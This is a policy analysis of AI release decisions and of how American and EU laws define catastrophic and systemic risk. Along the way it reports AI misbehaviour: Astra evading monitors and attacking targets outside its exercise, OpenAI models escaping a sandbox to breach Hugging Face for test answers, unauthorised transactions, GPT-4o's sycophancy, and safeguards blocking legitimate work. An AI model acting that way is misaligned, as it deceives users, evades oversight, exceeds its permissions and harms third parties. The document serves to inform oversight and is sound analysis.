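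Anthropic made a broader change in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause training or withhold a model if the required safeguards were not in place. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes risk reports that weigh its models' risks against their benefits. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also thought that one company might be unable to put some of the strongest security measures in place without a government's help.

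Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. A promise that a company would probably break under pressure isn't worth much either, and withdrawing it openly is more honest. But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors while believing that it is one of the careful ones. Once a company weighs the risk of catastrophe against benefits, a low risk is no longer strictly necessary for release. A large enough benefit, or a reckless enough competitor, could justify a risk that the company would once have called unacceptable.

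### The decision to release Astra

When OpenAI released Astra, it said that its safeguards were good enough and did not cite a competitor. This makes the case a useful test of whether the risk of severe harm can still delay a release.

According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. For models at this level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

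OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the others continue. After the Hugging Face breach, it had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. On 18 August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also said that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The paused run restarted on 28 August. Whether this satisfied the instruction to halt depends on what counts as specifying a standard. OpenAI described its new controls in blog posts but didn't add a Critical standard to the framework.

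It is much easier to prove that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. OpenAI had strong evidence for the Critical rating it gave Astra on 1 September, because Astra had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI chose this more severe rating even though the security company Irregular was more cautious. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in the hardest style, on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

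In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Four outside companies also looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

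Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, but the release did depend on the risk of severe harm. That risk delayed a valuable product, interrupted training and used a great deal of computing power.

It is harder to tell whether Astra met that condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests showed that it was more likely to respect restrictions. But Apollo considered tests of this kind weak evidence because Astra so often suspected it was being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises without specifying whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise.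 When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. The institute couldn't tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was a simulation had affected its behaviour.

Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership made the decision. The company published far more evidence than it would have if it had wanted to hide the difficulties, and most of the reasons to question the decision come from its own report.

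### Whether everyday harms can stop a release

OpenAI has withdrawn a model over a problem unrelated to catastrophic risk. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's explanation of what had gone wrong. The update did well on automated tests, and the users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. At the time, the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and severe risks. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress.

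In the terms of the chatbot thought experiment, the update passed because nothing in the release process could stop it, and OpenAI acted only after the public complained. The company then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them well. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models. Earlier tests in this area had focused on suicide and self-harm. Since then, avoiding catastrophe has not been sufficient for release under OpenAI's stated policy.

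The Astra system card shows that OpenAI does run these tests. The company simulated long conversations with difficult users to see whether Astra would encourage emotional dependence or respond badly to a mental health crisis. It also tested how Astra treats teenagers, how often it repeats factual errors that users had reported, and how well it answers medical questions. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of these areas.

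OpenAI doesn't say what score on these everyday harms would have led it to withhold the model. In biology, it names a threshold for every test and explains where the number came from. For mental health, it says that Astra improved on its predecessor, but a model can do that and still be bad. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" for its models' behaviour without saying how high it is.

OpenAI also gave Astra office tasks with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. With the normal rules about asking for a user's approval, Astra leaked data in 4.5% of the relevant tests and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3%, compared with 8.8% and 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users should see far fewer mistakes, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke them. But an outsider can't tell whether 4.5% was comfortably acceptable, barely acceptable or irrelevant to the decision to release the model.

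OpenAI has a stricter rule for misaligned behaviour inside the company. Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. For the public release, the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the 2025 promise suggests. Everyday harms can now block a model in principle, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how severe those harms would have to be to do so.

### Whether following a framework is enough to prevent catastrophe

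Everything so far assumes that a company that follows its framework will at least avoid catastrophe. There are reasons to doubt that too.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

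Nearly all the companies failed to state a numerical risk tolerance, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or establish a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. Without a numerical tolerance, a developer can't say whether the 4.5% in the Bayes example is a pass or a failure, so its leaders decide at the time what "sufficiently minimised" means.

A score of 35% rates a company's documents, not its safety, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores also depend on how the criteria were chosen and weighted, and some practices from aviation or nuclear power may not suit a technology that changes every few months. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Even so, the 52% ceiling is hard to dismiss as the failing of one careless company, because it reflects the best that the whole industry had written down.

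Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to developing superintelligence, have a more basic objection. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can establish a minimum level of capability and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they argue that current methods can't establish a maximum, reliably predict what future models will be able to do, or properly assess the risks from models that act on their own. On this view, better thresholds and more diligent testers would help somewhat, but developers shouldn't rely on tests as their main protection against catastrophe.

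One reply is that OpenAI already agrees about the lower bound and allows for it. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although one of the four tests for that level fell below the threshold and further laboratory studies might change the conclusion. If OpenAI is wrong that Astra falls short of Critical, the model will still have the safeguards for High. The Astra case also shows that tests can find a serious danger early enough for a company to slow down.

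This answers the part of MIRI's objection about dangers the tests detect. It is a much weaker answer for dangers they miss, because a company whose model wrongly passes will conclude that it needs no stronger safeguards. A defender of the frameworks could add that no test in any industry proves the absence of danger, and that a developer who waited for proof would never release anything. MIRI would probably accept never releasing the most capable models. Most companies would not, so they need some other reason to be confident that their models are safe.

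OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had written that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A developer making a safety case must give positive reasons to think a model is safe, and can't simply report that it found no danger. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability makes models behave in ways that are hard to foresee.

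## What counts as a catastrophe in American frontier AI laws

OpenAI did not need outside approval to release Astra, and the state laws on frontier models do not require such approval. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and notify the state of the most serious incidents. These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the three states define in the same words. The definition's best-known thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion, but a risk can exceed either many times over and still fall outside the definition.

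### California's definition

California wrote the definition and the other two states copied it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is foreseeable and material.
2. A developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. The harm would be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
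4. The harm would come from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would do something on a short list. It would give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it would evade the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, it would carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

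The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it attached no probability to either. Two honest developers could disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people is material, even though it equals 100 expected deaths. The foreseeability requirement also excludes dangers that nobody has anticipated, as OpenAI's plausibility criterion does.

Material contribution is easier to satisfy because the developer does not have to be the only or main cause of the harm. A terrorist's own part in an attack, for example, would not exclude the model's help from the definition.

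The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up slowly. California's definition doesn't allow deaths from a medical chatbot's bad advice to be added up over several years, though OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves room to do so. Damage to intangible property can count, but a fall in share value doesn't. A cyberattack that caused $200 million in repair costs and cut a company's market value by $5 billion would therefore fall well short of the financial threshold.

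The statute puts all this in one long sentence, which can be read another way. Grammatically, the words about a single incident and the listed conduct could apply only to the $1 billion in property losses. Any foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties from a frontier model would then qualify, whatever the model did. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally, which slightly supports this reading. But the list would then matter only for property losses, which is hard to believe because the list begins with weapons of mass destruction.

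### Why the harm and the conduct must both be present

Summaries of the definition can easily lose one of its two halves, the level of harm or the type of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank explainer, lists the casualty and damage figures as one item and the types of conduct as further items, with an "or" before the last. Read that way, any cyberattack that a frontier model carried out unsupervised would count as catastrophic, even if it hurt nobody. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, instead leaves the conduct out of its synopsis. The synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the conduct appears only in the full definition further down.

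A few invented cases show how much depends on the combination. Each assumes that the risk is foreseeable and material.

| What could happen | Enough harm? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 500 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills ten people | No | Yes | No |
| A model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, and the explosion kills 200 people | Yes | No | No |
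| A gang uses a model to hack hospitals, directing it at every step, and 60 patients die | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model escapes its developer's control and does $5 million of damage to another company | No | Yes | No |

The chemical plant case falls outside the definition because the model made a mistake. The model did not evade anyone's control, and the listed crimes do not include manslaughter or any other crime based on carelessness.

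The hospital case is more surprising because the attack probably falls outside the definition. Cyberattacks count only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, and the gang is overseeing this one closely. A prosecutor could argue that oversight by criminals isn't "meaningful", but the word naturally means that somebody is in charge. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking as a danger in its findings and mentioned malicious use as well as malfunction, so the definition seems narrower than the worry behind it. The definition has no such gap for weapons, because expert-level help from a model is enough.

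The statute also has three express exclusions. One covers information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion but is stricter with developers because a rival model's output can't serve as the public source. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model. The exclusion also applies only to information. A model that worked out why someone's attempt to make a toxin kept failing would be giving help that isn't publicly available, even if every fact it used were in print.

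Another exclusion covers the lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes lawful military uses of a model. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds almost nothing, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

### Critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is something that might happen. For things that have happened, SB 53 has a separate term, "critical safety incident", and a developer must report one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

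- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

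The breach of Hugging Face in 2026 was the first prominent test of these categories. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI considered the incident unprecedented.

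Almost anyone would call this a safety incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked it against each category and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The first three categories all require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The models probably did two of the things on California's list of conduct, evading their developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack that no person had ordered, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

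Only the deception category remained, and every part of it is open to argument. The models got round their developer's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may just have used every means they could find, and the public reports did not establish whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests is less of an obstacle. It covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

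Arnold and Llerena thought that the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because a breach with little financial damage falls far short of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. This argument is less convincing than the rest of their analysis. They made it in July, before OpenAI cited the breach in August as one of its reasons for rewriting its main safety framework, which suggests that the company had learned something from it about severe risks. Under the statute, a catastrophe can also result from an unsupervised cyberattack, and the breach was direct evidence that OpenAI's models could carry one out against a real company. A regulator could reasonably decide that this requirement was met, though it would still have to show deception.

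It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the breach to California. Hugging Face told law enforcement agencies about it. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had also told the federal authorities, but the FBI declined to comment. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, but this does not establish that it filed a report with California's Office of Emergency Services. Such a report would be exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymised.

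California may have learned of the breach another way. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Their frameworks must also cover models that get around oversight. A thorough summary from OpenAI for the summer of 2026 would mention Hugging Face. But the law largely lets developers decide what these assessments contain, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to assess less if they only have to report what they assess.

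Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the form of the fourth category. It is a chain of necessary conditions, several of which nobody can check without investigating, yet a report is supposed to start the investigation. They would make deception or loss of control sufficient for a report without making either one necessary, and would add any event that reveals unexpected abilities or a failure of security. This would produce many more reports, but they answer that the existing reports are short and easy to write, and that most could be filed on a relaxed timetable, with rapid notice only for emergencies. That answer is persuasive if a report needs little more than a date and a paragraph of description. It would be weaker if states began to demand the detail that Arnold and Llerena also want, such as how the models escaped and how long it took anyone to notice.

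The case for a wider trigger is also stronger if breaches like this are common, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they are. KQED noted that OpenAI had disclosed an escape by another unreleased model one day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. By then, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed any containment failures. The other developers may have had none, or may have had some and not disclosed them.

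### How California arrived at this wording

California's earlier attempt to regulate frontier models, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), used the term "critical harm". The term covered weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes a model committed largely autonomously, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A catch-all clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. That clause would have let courts treat an unlisted disaster as a critical harm, and the later laws have no equivalent.

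SB 1047 would also have attached much broader requirements to its definition. According to a July 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier bill would have prohibited the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would have required developers to have a way to shut their models down and to submit to outside audits.

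Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do. He also objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security. He feared that people would treat compliance with one demanding law, or exemption from it, as sufficient proof that a model was safe. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, but it requires much less of their developers and so gives the public less reason to draw that conclusion.

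The definition changed a good deal during the summer of 2025, between the draft that the committee analysed in July and the law that Newsom signed in September:

| | July 2025 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial bar | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting share values |
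| Time frame | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Theft of model weights | Always a critical safety incident | Only if it leads to death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death, injury or financial damage | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |

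Halving the casualty threshold widened the definition, but nearly every other change narrowed it. The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that weakened the bill in response to opponents. The earlier draft would have covered the gang that hacked hospitals, because it included assistance with a cyberattack. It would also have covered, as a single scheme, a fraud that a model carried out over several months.

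The old wording would very probably have covered the Hugging Face breach as well, because OpenAI lost control of its models and the intrusion caused Hugging Face financial damage. The signed law keeps part of the earlier approach in its whistleblower chapter, where stolen weights count as an incident if they lead to property damage. The duty to report has no such provision, so if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was injured, unless the theft also met one of the other tests.

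### New York and Illinois

New York followed a similar path. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also defined a safety incident more broadly, including any event that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The Hugging Face breach would have had a good chance of qualifying.

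The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the 2025 text and substituted California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they establish that it has occurred or know enough to reasonably believe so, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline applies only to events that developers must report. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law.

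Illinois adopted the same definitions in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026. The act also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed bill, a late draft from the Illinois General Assembly, audits start in 2028. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good, so a developer with weak promises could pass every year by keeping them.

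Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models got out in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three statutes appear to be deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Other commentators emphasise how little the states attempted. The law firm Akerman described the Illinois bill as intentionally modest and argued that this modesty made it important, since few people would object to some regulation of weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest bills had failed and that those mirroring industry practice had become law.

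Because of that pattern, the statutes are not fully independent support for the companies' view of safety. The companies wrote frameworks about catastrophic risk, legislators then required such frameworks, and the more demanding alternatives lost, so the agreement between companies and states is partly a result of bargaining. The agreement is also incomplete on a point of substance, since California's threshold of 50 casualties is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

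The definition of "catastrophic risk" may be hard to revise. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but it is not required to review this one. New York's oversight office can recommend updates to any part of the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### What happens when a model poses a catastrophic risk

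A developer might find in its own tests that its new model poses a catastrophic risk as California defines it. SB 53 would require the company to publish summaries of the assessment and its results, avoid misleading the public about them, and follow its own framework. Releasing the model would therefore break the law if the company had committed in its framework to withhold such models. If it had committed only to weigh the risk against the benefits, it could do so, publish its summaries and release the model without violating SB 53.

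The drafters knew this could happen. The July version of the bill would have required developers to explain their reasoning if they released a model that posed a catastrophic risk. The signed law lacks even that requirement, though developers still have to describe how they review their safeguards before a release.

Under the three state laws, avoiding catastrophe is not even a necessary condition for lawful release. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill would have made it one. The enacted laws use the concept of catastrophe to determine what a company must write about, what it must report, and when whistleblowers have special protection. Any rule against releasing a dangerous model has to come from the company's own framework, which the company can change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

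This is a weakness if the laws are meant to stop catastrophes directly, but less of one if they are meant to find out how likely catastrophes are. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement SB 53. Policymakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may act too late, so the law requires companies to disclose evidence that can inform better rules. They call the law a critical first step that should not be the last. On this view, it would be unfair to criticize SB 53 for not defining a safe model.

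But the account makes the narrow definition of an incident harder to defend. The authorities will usually learn about an incident that has already killed someone, even without SB 53. Legislators most need evidence about near misses, which the September amendments removed from the definition. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED after the Hugging Face breach that he still considered the law strong but that the work was not finished.

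None of the three statutes defines "safe". In SB 53, the word appears in the provisions on a public computing cluster, which is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The legislature did not explain how these differ, but listing them separately suggests that a system could be safe without being equitable. In its findings, the legislature wrote that it intended to increase transparency and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's findings are nearly identical. Neither legislature claimed that a developer that complied with its act would have a safe model.

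### A federal version

The most developed attempt to turn the state laws into a national one is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated on 4 June 2026. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, it would apply the approach of California, New York and Illinois nationally and displace other state law. Developers would report on their safeguards and on safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

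The draft would also go further than the states by having the federal center license independent organisations to audit the largest developers. The GW study compares this to American product-safety law, under which somebody checks a product against requirements before it reaches the market. Because an assessor has to decide whether a model passes, whatever the assessor checks becomes the working definition of "safe", which a state statute that only triggers paperwork can leave undefined. If the requirements dealt only with catastrophic risk, a model could pass the federal audit while treating borrowers unfairly, and its developer would be tempted to advertise the pass as proof of safety. Legislators could avoid this by naming the certificate after what it covers.

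California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The engrossed version of Illinois's bill would also require the federal regime to include comparable audits. If Congress kept the states' definition of a critical safety incident, it would be as unclear nationally as it is in California whether an event like the Hugging Face breach qualifies.

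### Separate laws for other harms

California's SB 53 regulates some of the more speculative risks from AI, and the legislature dealt with other harms elsewhere. The committee's September analysis of the bill discusses deepfakes, biased systems, privacy violations and lost jobs, and notes that some of these have already had real-world effects. It describes loss of control of AI and widespread social harm by malicious actors as less established dangers.

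California passed SB 243 in the same session. It was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted that autumn, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. They must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The law sets no minimum for the number of victims or for the computing power used by the chatbot's developer.

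Other states have divided the subject similarly. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) described some legislatures as working on frontier models while others concentrated on companion chatbots, mental health treatment or automated decisions. California already required developers to publish information about their training data, and it required an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in its own agencies. SB 53 provides that its obligations add to those under other laws and do not replace them. New York's act contains the same provision.

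A company that builds a general-purpose chatbot may therefore have to satisfy one statute about weapons and another about suicidal teenagers. It is reasonable to divide the rules this way, because a minimum of 50 casualties makes sense for a rule about engineered epidemics but not for one about self-harm. However, nobody can learn California's view of safe AI from SB 53 alone, and a harm can fall outside both statutes. The explosion at the chemical plant is too accidental for SB 53 and has nothing to do with companionship, so its victims would have to rely on whatever general law applies to dangerous machinery.

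## The European Union's wider definition of systemic risk

The explosion at the chemical plant falls outside California's frontier law, but it is more likely to count under the European Union's AI Act. The Act regulates hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots as well as the most advanced models. Its aim under Article 1 is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment (from the copy kept by ETO, which hosts the AGORA archive). The Act uses the term "systemic risk" where the American states use "catastrophic risk", and its definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

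### The definition part by part

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act, reproduces the definition. A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
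3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on a model to the people who use them.

Several of these elements have no counterpart in the American definition, and the reverse is also true:

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | No minimum | More than 50 in total |
| Financial loss | No minimum, but a significant impact on the EU market | More than $1 billion in property |
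| Harm to rights or society | Counts | Does not count |
| Time frame | No limit | A single incident |
| What the model does | Anything | Something on a short list |
| Link to advanced capabilities | The risk must be specific to them | A frontier model must materially contribute |
| Spread | The risk must be able to spread at scale | No requirement |

The Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risk, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 110*). Under another recital, the harm AI causes can be immaterial and can include psychological and societal harm (*EU UK AI Navigator*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

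The European definition is stricter in one way, because the risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. A much weaker model could also misread a sensor at a chemical plant, so a resulting explosion might not meet this condition, even though the preamble mentions major accidents. A regulator could reply that nobody would let a weaker model run the plant. Discrimination raises the same problem, and most of the disagreement about how wide the definition is concerns what "specific" means.

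### The other layers and when they apply

A company that controls systemic risk still has to meet the Act's other requirements. The Act bans some practices, such as AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. It also sets requirements for "high-risk" uses, which the European Commission describes as those that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights. Under its transparency rules, people using a chatbot must be told that they are dealing with AI. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk.

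Not all of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses (The National Law Review). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives most of the other dates. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds the grace period for marking AI-generated content.

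| Layer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | Enforceable since 2 August 2026. Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent began on 2 December |
| Transparency | Applies since 2 August 2026. Developers of older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
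| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus therefore delayed the high-risk rules, which deal most directly with unfair treatment, and left the rules on systemic risk in force. For now, the European regime is closer to the American one than the text of the Act suggests. But according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, so companies can more easily look for discrimination before the high-risk rules require them to.

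### What companies promise under the code of practice

The Act leaves open how a developer should assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers one way of doing it. Signing is voluntary. The text of its safety chapter, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess:

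- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The word "accidents" might bring in the chemical plant after all, though the drafters were mainly concerned with weapons and dangerous materials.

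Signatories must also list further possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. The Code's essential characteristics of a systemic risk repeat the three conditions in the Act. Other characteristics, such as how fast a harm arrives and whether it can be reversed, only contribute to the judgement. A slow and reversible harm is therefore more likely to count under the Code than under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

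For each risk on the final list, the company must define measurable tiers of danger based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, but not for the four specified risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for manipulation, so it seems not to meet this requirement, unless the unpublished version contains them.

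The company then judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin for tests that understate what a model can do and for safeguards that users might get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed. It must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

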